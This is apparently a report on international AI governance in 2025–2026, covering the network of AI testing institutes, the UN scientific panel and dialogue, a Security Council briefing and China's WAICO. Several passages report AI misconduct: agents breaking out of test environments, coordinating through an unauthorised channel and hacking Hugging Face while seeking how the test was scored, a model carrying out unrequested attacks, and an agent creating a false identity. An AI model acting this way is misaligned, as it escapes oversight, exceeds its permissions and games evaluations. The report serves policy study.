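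Marking was also harder. The automated markers disagreed with people in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the marker and the language, and were generally too lenient. Some agents also detected that the setting was artificial. One created a false identity for a social security application and then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". The institutes concluded that they needed more realistic tools and had to agree in advance on what counts as a failure in ambiguous cases.

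The United States did not take part. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no further joint exercise published by October 2026. Two members, the Singaporean and Korean institutes, continued on a smaller scale. They tested how agents leak data during twelve routine tasks, such as onboarding a new employee (*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026).

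### Who runs the tests

Adan and colleagues also used the published reports to record what each member did in the three exercises. "Ran models" includes members that only repeated or varied a test that another institute led.

| Member | Exercises with a recorded role | Led | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
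| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| European Union | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

These figures may understate the smaller roles, because the pilot report names only its three leaders. Still, two institutes clearly do most of the work. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the marking guides. Canada is in a similar position despite being a rich country, so money does not fully explain the pattern. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the documents cannot show whether either country wanted a larger role.

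The arrangement is efficient, since an institute that contributes Kiswahili speakers doesn't also need servers. But it leaves the people best able to spot a bad marking system with little control over it. In the agent exercise, the automated markers were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kiswahili was Kenya's responsibility, and India, where most speakers of the other two languages live, is not a member.

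### A new name and a British coordinator

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the NeurIPS research conference, and adopted the present name, which drops the word "safety", as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reports. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new focus reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain and the United States had both removed "Safety" from their own institutes' names earlier that year, and the network's new name probably made it easier for the United States to stay. The members had worked on measurement from the start, so the new name also describes their joint tests better than the old one did.

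Britain became Network Coordinator at the same time. It helps shape the programme and leads the drafting of guidance, but the announcement does not mention any authority over the other members.

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement from the San Diego talks. Most are ordinary scientific practice, such as deciding in advance what a test is for and reporting how uncertain the results are. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* shows that agreement was limited. Participants had not settled how much evaluators should disclose, whether every test needs a theory of how the ability it measures could cause harm, or even how flexible a template for test reports should be.

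The US government presented the same text differently. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST describes CAISI as the Network's founder and says that CAISI's participation should promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It adds that CAISI will continue to advocate for US interests there. All governments pursue their interests in such bodies, but the British announcements describe the Network as a way to build trust and share knowledge, and they don't name an adversary.

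### The first guide to good practice

The members of the Network (NAAIMES) met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside another research conference, and completed the Network's guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide is for third-party evaluators who test models for businesses and governments, and it covers tests in which software, often another language model, marks the answers.

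Several of its rules deal with problems from the joint tests. Evaluators should always mark answers in the same way. They may adapt their instructions to each model to measure its best performance, but should keep them fixed to compare models under identical conditions. These rules would have made clear that the teams behind the three SQuAD2.0 scores were measuring different things, though they would not have made the scores equal. Evaluators should also check automated marks against human ones on a representative sample, and record which version of a model they tested and whether its safeguards were on.

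An evaluator who keeps adjusting the instructions until the score rises, and then reports the score on the same questions, will overstate the model's ability. The guide calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and the members' most concrete advice is to avoid it by splitting the questions into separate sets. As a rule of thumb, a handful are used for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for adjusting the test, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final result.

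The guide leaves out the tests that matter most for severe risks: tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, measurements of how likely a model is to misbehave, and studies of how much a model helps a person with a task. AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra examined an agent and its tendency to misbehave, so a second institute could not have relied on the guide to repeat the work. The guide also excludes the interpretation of results, even though the 2024 mission statement gave this as an example of what members should develop together. Two institutes that follow the guide can therefore produce comparable scores but disagree about which scores are dangerous.

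Some members published papers on the open questions. Canada argues for as much openness as possible, except about details that would help someone build a weapon or break a safeguard. France advises evaluators with little money to ask first which decision a test should inform. Singapore writes about testing whole products, not only the models inside them. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members will now work on further guidance, particularly on agents.

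### China and India outside

Nearly all the founding members had signed the Seoul statement of intent, but China had not. The mission statement neither mentions nor excludes China. Chinese membership would be hard to reconcile with the American aim of countering authoritarian influence, and the Network has no admission procedure that other members could use to push for it.

It is also unclear which body would represent China. The closest counterpart to the institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which a group of Chinese research organisations presented around the Paris summit in February 2025. The group includes Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the industry ministry. The association is a coalition, not a government laboratory like AISI. At first it mainly represented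 China in international talks, while the individual organisations did the technical work. Its structure is an obstacle to joining the Network but not a decisive one, since the Network already accepts "government mandated offices" as well as institutes.

The Network has no Chinese member, so it knows less about how Chinese developers and officials test their models before release, which is where a shared method would be most useful. China can read the Network's guide and download the British and Singaporean testing software, but it has no say in the next version.

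India is a simpler case because it has no working institute to send. The government announced one in January 2025, with a central hub in the IT ministry and branches in companies and research institutions, but did not advertise for a director until May 2026. Rudra Chaudhuri, who works for an initiative linked to an Indian think tank, complained about the delay in an autumn 2026 article in the Hindustan Times, arguing that India has a voice in most of the forums where standards are emerging, but that "a voice without evidence carries little weight". He wants India to develop tests for its own languages and for the risks developing countries face. The poor marking in Hindi and Telugu supports his argument, although an institute would also have to recruit people who can run such tests.

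### Should the Network grow?

The least controversial way to widen the Network would be to admit willing partners such as Germany and Italy, and India once its institute is running. They would mainly add languages and staff. Adan and colleagues care less about the number of members than about the terms of participation. They propose that every participant in a joint test should lead at least one category of harm, including its scoring, and have direct access to the models and computing power. Participants should also be able to publish separately and keep using the tools they helped to build. Without such terms, new members might do little more than translate.

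China could join in a more limited way, for example by running public benchmarks on open-weight models alongside the members. Repeating the pilot would reveal nothing secret and would show whether a Chinese and an American laboratory get the same score from the same model.

The published joint tests relied mostly on public questions, open-weight models and free software, so the risk of leaks is a weak reason to keep the group that runs them small. France did contribute an internal cyber benchmark, though, and it might not have done so if China had taken part.

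Coordination would also be harder with thirty institutes. Three teams needed weekly meetings and shared code to agree on a maths score, and the San Diego participants could not agree on a report template. The later exercises reduced the problem because the leaders chose common software and ran most of the tests themselves, but this approach would leave new members with little influence, as Adan and colleagues complain.

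The American position is probably the biggest obstacle. The United States has already missed one exercise and might lose interest altogether if China were admitted. The other nine members could still develop methods, but they would lose the institute with the closest ties to most frontier companies. Britain has a particular reason to avoid a quarrel, because Washington briefly interrupted its early access to American models.

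Small size is only part of the reason the Network works. The same ten members produced three joint tests within nine months and then published no more for over a year, so the number of members cannot explain the change. The work has depended on the willingness of a few institutes, above all those of Singapore and Britain, to do most of it. Avoiding questions on which the members' governments might disagree, such as where to set a capability threshold, also helped.

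This makes the Network a poor core for a wider body with authority over frontier AI. It has no secretariat and has never made a binding decision, and its American member openly uses it to compete with China. It is better suited to supplying methods. A wider body that wanted countries to compare test results could start from the Network's guide and software instead of writing its own, but it would need to give institutes outside the ten a say in how the markers work.

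## The United Nations panel, dialogue and Security Council

The United Nations has the wide membership that the Network lacks. All 193 member states sit in its General Assembly, which in August 2025 created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting on AI governance. Neither the panel nor the meeting can test models. The Security Council has also begun to discuss frontier AI. It can make decisions that bind every member state, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

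### Two bodies from one resolution

In September 2024, world leaders agreed to set up the panel and the dialogue as part of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement. The UN General Assembly settled the details in a four-page resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which passed without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to General Assembly records.

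The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They summarise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The panel publishes one report a year, and shorter thematic briefs when it sees a need.

An open call for the panel drew more than 2,600 candidates, according to the UN press release *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (EIN Presswire, 2026). The Secretary-General chose 40 of them for their expertise, with attention to region and gender, and the General Assembly appointed them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, so the United States and China, whose companies make almost all the leading models, can hold at most four seats between them. UN employees cannot serve. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and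 personal interests, and members must continue to do so.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society. It meets once a year for up to two days, alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside another UN event. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the topics and write a summary. The resolution does not call for the meeting to negotiate a declaration.

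Neither the panel nor the dialogue has its own budget. The Secretary-General must support them "within existing resources", and the Assembly encourages states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions. These contributions must be made public, but the resolution sets no limit on them, so an AI company could help pay for the panel that assesses its products.

The resolution confines both bodies to non-military AI. This complicates work on frontier models, because a model that can find security flaws in a bank's software can also find them in an army's. The panel's report must also be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe the effects of testing models before release but cannot tell governments to require such tests. Neither body has the power to inspect companies, demand information or set rules.

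### The vote on the members

The consensus broke down in February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the panel. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 member states did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*.

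The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", although her government had let the resolution pass six months earlier. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank. The British representative urged the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

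The American vote against the panel could not stop it, because no state has a veto in the General Assembly. American opposition may matter more in practice, because the panel relies on voluntary cooperation and most frontier AI companies are American.

Ukraine objected to one person, but others doubt the panel's independence more generally. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the panel's claim to be non-political needs more support, because deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is a political choice. This is true of any such panel, but a published method of the kind Britain asked for would at least let readers see how the members made these choices.

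### The first report and the first brief

The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after three months of work. It covers seven domains, including AI science, the economy, security, human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Ressa told reporters that the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Requiring consensus makes the findings harder to dismiss but delays warnings. The panel pointed out that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act.

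The first thematic brief came out on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it dealt with a single incident that July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

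Researchers had long warned that loss of control requires three things: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Bengio said that all three were now present together in a real system. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the immediate lesson is that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The panel worries more about how developers train agents today. It warns that an agent can emerge from training with aims nobody gave it, break safety rules it understands and hide what it is doing. If so, stronger security will help only until agents understand it well enough to plan around it.

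Such a goal can be mundane. METR, a research organisation that investigated the attack, concluded in August that the agents' main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It does not predict a severe case, but it does not find the uncertainty reassuring. It suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because an agent's local failure can spread across borders. The panel is not allowed to prescribe anything, but this comes close to telling governments that company rules are not enough.

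### Two reports led by the same scientist

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in between.

| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 40 members from 37 countries | About 100 experts, led by Bengio |
| Role of states | The General Assembly appoints the members | About 30 governments nominate advisers |
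| Secretariat | UN technology office, with staff from other UN agencies | UK AI Security Institute |
| Scope | All non-military AI, including its benefits | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI |
| Policy advice | None | None |

The panel and the Safety Report overlap heavily on frontier risks, where they draw on much the same published research. The Safety Report can go deeper because it doesn't have to cover farming or education. The panel has the stronger mandate, and a government that distrusts the Safety Report because of its British secretariat has less reason to distrust a report whose authors it helped appoint. The same scientist has a leading role in both, so the reports are unlikely to contradict each other but are also less useful as checks on each other.

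*The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI* (Phillips, 2026) compares the UN's AI panel to the IPCC, the UN's climate science body. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, whereas the AI panel's findings need no approval from the UN. The panel can therefore publish faster and more bluntly, but no government has committed itself to the conclusions.

### What the panel can know without access to models

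The panel depends on what companies, institutes and researchers publish. It can cite AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks in a simulation, but it cannot repeat the test or check how realistic the setting was. It may not know about tests whose results stayed secret. The panel can therefore establish that a model can do something dangerous, but not how common the problem is across companies, because companies mostly decide which cases become public.

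According to Phillips's summary of the panel's report, companies know far more than society about whether their models are safe, and without independent assessment, assurance of safety depends largely on the companies' goodwill.

The Hugging Face incident was unusually well documented. The victim, another company, disclosed the attack, and OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on 26 August. The panel's brief followed 26 days later. If the agents had misbehaved only inside OpenAI's own systems, the panel might have had nothing to analyse.

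On the day of the brief, UN Secretary-General António Guterres invited outside experts, including those from frontier AI companies and safety institutes, to work with the panel. In the same post, quoted by Asianet Newsable (2026), he welcomed a Finnish–Norwegian call for a new international institution. The resolution already lets the panel consult outside experts informally, so his invitation creates no new right.

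Engineers could still improve the panel's work by explaining how they ran a test or pointing out errors in a draft, and institutes could say which published claims they find weak. But an institute would have to keep the secrets of the companies it works with, and the resolution has no procedure for handling confidential material. A company would take a risk by telling the panel's 40 members, in 37 countries, how to get around its safeguards.

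Companies can also gain influence through informal advice. The disclosure rules apply to candidates and members of the panel, but not to the outsiders it consults, so a company could shape a chapter without readers knowing. The panel could reduce this risk by publishing the names and employers of the people it consults.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, has proposed requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. This would help the panel more, because it could study a failure directly without access to the model. Sharing traces would not suit every case, since a trace from a test on biological weapons could itself be dangerous.

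### The first Dialogue in Geneva

The panel presented its report at the first session of the Dialogue, on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports that more than 4,200 people attended from nearly 170 states, a slightly lower number of states than early press reports gave. The paper found very little common ground in the participants' written statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to be grounded in human rights law, but the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The statements also included little about which forum should prevent AI from becoming a threat to peace or security.

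Many participants wanted wider access to AI. Governments had expressed a similar priority during the preparations, when more than 1,500 organisations and individuals sent written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others ranked safety first. This is further evidence that attention to severe risks declined at the later AI summits partly because most governments care more about other things.

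The meeting ended with a call for an inclusive, beneficial and collaborative system of AI governance, as reported in Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). That is very general, but two days of discussion among thousands of people could hardly have produced a testing standard. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in Geneva that finding agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible", according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*

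The co-chairs of the next session, in New York in May 2027, must consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. The Assembly may use the same review to decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

### Four experts before the Security Council

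The Security Council held formal meetings on AI in July 2023 and December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). On 23 September 2026 it met for the first time specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. France held the Council's presidency, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting.

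France argued that the subject belongs in the Council because AI makes it easier to obtain dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The Council set a precedent for this reasoning in Resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliged all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups. According to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip*, a European diplomat gave Reuters a more speculative reason, that interacting algorithms might one day trigger a war.

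Bengio and the heads of three companies briefed the Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists their proposals:

- Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared reporting mechanism and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also called for licences for frontier AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.
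- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and secure channels through which governments and technical experts could warn each other of new threats.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify each other's commitments.
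- Delangue wanted more openness and more open-source AI, and warned against letting frightening stories about AI drive decisions.

Although they disagreed about openness, all four asked for better incident reporting. This is probably their easiest proposal to adopt, because a government can warn others about a failure without accepting a limit on its own companies.

The states disagreed more. Barrot urged them to write common rules within the UN. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, called for rigorous testing and more transparency from companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He also praised AISI for "working hand in glove with the United States", according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The White House's request to withhold new models from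 AISI became public the next day.

The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any global regulator, as MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports. He wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing best practices. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He also attacked exclusive "small circles" that force countries to choose sides, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026).

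Russia's position received less attention, but Russia can veto a binding resolution. Its deputy ambassador agreed that humans must stay in control of AI, but said that each state should decide on its own controls, according to the Chinese news report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). He also wanted any dialogue to be between governments and based on consensus. The United States, which also has a veto, likewise wants to leave the rules to individual states. A narrow ban on AI-assisted biological weapons might avoid a veto, since it would mostly extend duties that states already have.

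An article in IPS Journal the following month criticised the choice of speakers. It noted that, apart from member states' representatives, the Council heard nobody from the Global South or civil society and no women, and that Bengio was the only speaker from outside the industry. Inviting Ressa, his co-chair, would have been an easy remedy. The criticism is fair, and its most important point is the number of company heads. Altman and Amodei know more about their models than any diplomat, but they have a commercial interest in any future rules. Nobody from a national institute briefed the Council, although an institute's tests would have given it evidence from outside the companies.

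The article's other complaint is that the Council's mandate limited the discussion to peace and security, leaving out jobs, inequality and mental health. This is less convincing, because the Dialogue exists to discuss such matters and many Council members said they did not want to intrude on other UN bodies. The narrow mandate also kept the meeting focused on severe risks.

### What universal membership is worth

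The panel's first report came 21 months after the Global Digital Compact, and the Assembly will not review the results until at least three years after the compact. Most of this delay comes from negotiations between governments. The scientists produced their report in three months and issued their brief less than ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack was disclosed, so the UN can warn its members fairly quickly even if it cannot make them act.

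The lack of testing capacity is harder to overcome. AISI has over 100 technical staff, while the panel has 40 members and a secretariat that must manage within existing resources. More money would not be enough, because the UN would still need models to test, and American companies would be unlikely to provide access to them against their government's wishes.

Universal membership is most useful to states that have neither an AI company nor a working institute. They get a scientific assessment that does not come from the companies or the US or Chinese governments, and they can question its authors in the General Assembly. Interest is also growing. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, compared with five in 2022. However, mentioning AI does not commit a government to anything, and many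 may have been thinking mainly of access to the technology.

Governments can pursue access and safety together. The panel found that many countries lack the expertise to evaluate advanced AI, and governments asked for capacity-building more than anything else in the preparations for Geneva. If some of that help went into training evaluators, more countries could test open-weight models themselves in their own languages.

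## The World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai

Nine days after the Geneva Dialogue ended, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which promises the wider access to AI that many governments had asked for at the Dialogue. WAICO is based in Shanghai and is not part of the United Nations. Its founders have announced a lot about training and development but almost nothing about testing frontier models.

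### From a declaration to a treaty

WAICO grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023, the year of the Bletchley summit. The initiative is a declaration about openness, respect for sovereignty and help for countries that have fallen behind in AI, but it did not set up an organisation. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) kept the emphasis on development but added that AI must be safe, reliable, controllable and fair.

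Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). He also announced a thirteen-point action plan. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) list the plan's six principles in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*. "Safety and controllability" is fourth, after benefit to people, sovereignty and development.

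Xi took the proposal to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies that November (Fudan University, *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The Chinese government said at a press conference in June 2026 that it was accelerating the preparations (CGTN, 2026). But no country had formally announced that it would join until the signing on 16 July, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026).

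Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres in the audience. The World AI Conference opened the next day. It drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Many of the governments that sent representatives to Shanghai therefore did not sign.

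### What the agreement settles

The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). It aims to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

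Other members' summaries are more concrete. RCC, a body through which post-Soviet states cooperate on communications, lists three functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source software. The Russian business site Klerk adds that WAICO will help members exchange technology, coordinate national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and bring AI into industry and medicine.

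These accounts leave out most of what would show who controls the organisation, including its organs, its voting rule, the members' contributions and the number of ratifications needed to bring the treaty into force. Guey and colleagues found in June that the founders had not yet defined who would fund the organisation or make its decisions. They gave each body up to five points for how complete its structure was, based on its charter, staff, funding, decision rules and membership, and WAICO got one. The signing has since produced a treaty and a group of founding members.

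The voting rule will matter most. If every member has one vote, the African and Asian members can outvote China. If decisions need consensus, any member can block them, whether it is China or Togo. If votes or staff posts are allocated by financial contribution, China will probably dominate, because it has by far the largest economy among the known members.

China became the first country to ratify the agreement when the standing committee of its legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, according to Yicai, a Chinese business outlet. The Russian government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, the news agency Tatar-inform reported. China is the depositary, the government that keeps the official text and records who has ratified.

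It is unclear whether the treaty is in force. Klerk dates both the agreement and the Russian decree accepting it to 26 November, but may have mistaken the decree's date for the agreement's. Only China and Russia are known to have completed the procedure, and on 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry still described the organisation as under preparation.

### Who has joined

China is one of the 29 founders. Some announcements can be read as saying that 29 other countries signed alongside it, but Tatar-inform counts Russia, China and 27 more. Stan's regional breakdown also adds up to 28 countries besides China, with six named members from Europe and Latin America, 10 from Africa and 12 from Asia.

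Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In November, the Chinese foreign ministry put the total at 38, so one more country must have signed.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 13, including China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
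| Africa | 10, including Cameroon and Ethiopia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

The 38 members are about a fifth of the countries in the UN. *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, in The Business Times, notes that none of them is in the G7 or the EU. Companies from six countries made the safety pledge of May 2024, and China is apparently the only one of the six that has joined. The United States, Canada and France are in the G7, and the public announcements do not name South Korea or the United Arab Emirates as members.

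On paper, WAICO is still an inclusive forum. Its agreement stresses open participation without conditions on a country's political system or values, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. In November 2026, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, which cites the South China Morning Post. The invitation came just before President Trump was due at a summit in Shenzhen, so it may have been mainly a diplomatic gesture.

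In practice, WAICO's membership is as one-sided as that of the Network of national institutes. None of the 24 WAICO members named in these announcements and reports belongs to the Network. The full list could include a Network member, such as Kenya, but for now the two groups look almost entirely separate.

### Training places and weather warnings

Xi made several offers to developing countries the day after the signing. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese magazine Caixin, reports that China will provide 5,000 AI training places over five years. China will also set up centres for applying AI with six regional and political groupings, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN. It also wants to bring Mazu, its AI system for early weather warnings, to 30 countries.

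These are promises by the Chinese government, and it isn't clear which of them WAICO will carry out. The training programme is also small. A thousand places a year would give each of the other 37 signatories about 27, or fewer if China also trains people from countries that have not signed. A small finance or health ministry could still gain a lot from a few trained people. The UN panel and Dialogue have no budget of their own, so they cannot offer even a training programme of this size.

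Access to models is less of an attraction than it seems, because anyone can download open-weight models from Alibaba or DeepSeek without a treaty. Poorer countries tend to lack computing power and people who know how to use it. Tehran Times reports that an Iranian official asked for affordable access to models, computing power and infrastructure at a meeting in Beijing, which it calls WAICO's first summit. The speakers it names were officials, not ministers, so "summit" probably overstates the meeting's rank.

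### Very little on frontier safety

The WAICO agreement mentions safe AI as a general aim, but none of the functions that China, Russia and RCC have described is a safety function in a strict sense. They do not include model testing, incident reporting or capability thresholds.

The work on technical standards comes closest to frontier AI safety, because a standard can specify how to test a model for dangerous abilities. But RCC lists the harmonising of standards next to interoperability and open source, which suggests that WAICO will be more concerned with making products compatible than with such tests. On 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South.

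In his speech to the conference, Xi asked for greater awareness of AI's risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He proposed mostly domestic means, such as Chinese laws, application standards and ethical guidelines. Chinese research institutions that study frontier risks have no announced role in WAICO.

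Iran's delegation wanted WAICO to have a department for AI ethics, a wider subject than frontier safety, and an Iranian official said that some members liked the idea. The proposal suggests that the founders had not planned such a department. An Iranian official also used the meeting to blame American and Israeli use of AI for the deaths of 168 pupils at an Iranian school, and to urge the international community to take the risks of military AI seriously. The UN panel and Dialogue may not deal with military AI, so WAICO could fill a gap there, but such accusations would make it harder to bring in Western governments.

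Guey and colleagues tried to measure these priorities. They scored fifteen bodies and documents 0, 0.5 or 1 on their emphasis on various principles, then added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracted those for rights and safety. WAICO's total was +2, the UN's panel and Dialogue 0, the Network −1 and the EU's AI Act −2.

The scores show that WAICO differs from the Western bodies, but they are poor evidence that it neglects safety. Its list of functions is better evidence. The formula puts rights and safety on the same side, but a government can reject language about human rights and still want tests for biological weapons. A body with full marks for sovereignty, development, openness and safety, and none for rights, would also get +2. The paper appeared a month before the signing, so it had to rely on WAICO's proposed design.

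### Help for the excluded, and influence for China

China presents WAICO as an answer to the exclusion of poorer states. On the evening of the signing, Wang Yi told his Pakistani counterpart that the organization was meant to let countries of the Global South benefit equally and to avoid an "intelligence divide", according to 吳 in *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與 促進AI國際合作全球治理*. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan thought WAICO could become a leading institution for global AI.

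Existing arrangements do exclude many countries. The Network has one African member, and almost all company agreements are with the American or British government. The Global Partnership on AI, founded in 2020 by mostly wealthy countries, describes its members as sharing democratic values, which rules out authoritarian governments. In June 2026 a single American order cut off every foreign user's access to Anthropic's two newest models. An Ethiopian minister could want another source of AI, and a seat in a body that discusses it, without admiring the Chinese government.

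Critics see WAICO as an instrument of Chinese power. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* claims in its headline that China wants to dictate the rules for AI. The Business Times argues, more subtly, that WAICO can shape how the world uses AI without any formal authority. This is plausible. If Chinese teachers train a country's officials on Chinese systems, and the country then adopts technical standards that suit those systems, it will probably place its next large order with a Chinese supplier. Huawei presented its new Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a system of linked AI chips for large data centres, at the same conference where Xi spoke.

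China also wants allies against American export controls, which since 2022 have restricted its purchases of advanced chips. In his speech, Xi opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI. In Beijing, the Iranian delegation similarly criticised technological restrictions and "unilateral coercive measures".

Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, explain WAICO as an example of competitive regime creation. The political scientists Morse and Keohane used this term in 2014 for cases where states dissatisfied with existing institutions found new ones to contest the existing institutions' rules. The theory fits, because WAICO lets China lead a body without having to get into the G7 or the Network. The other members joined voluntarily, and Brazil, which also attended Bletchley, can still work with Western governments.

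Both readings are right, because China can gain influence by offering something that poorer states want and richer states have mostly failed to provide. Western governments also use such bodies for influence. The United States, for example, aims to spread "American values" through the Network. WAICO's budget and appointments will show how the benefits are shared. If members can choose its head, direct its money and get training on non-Chinese systems, it will be more than a channel for selling Chinese ones.

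### Guterres and the place of the UN

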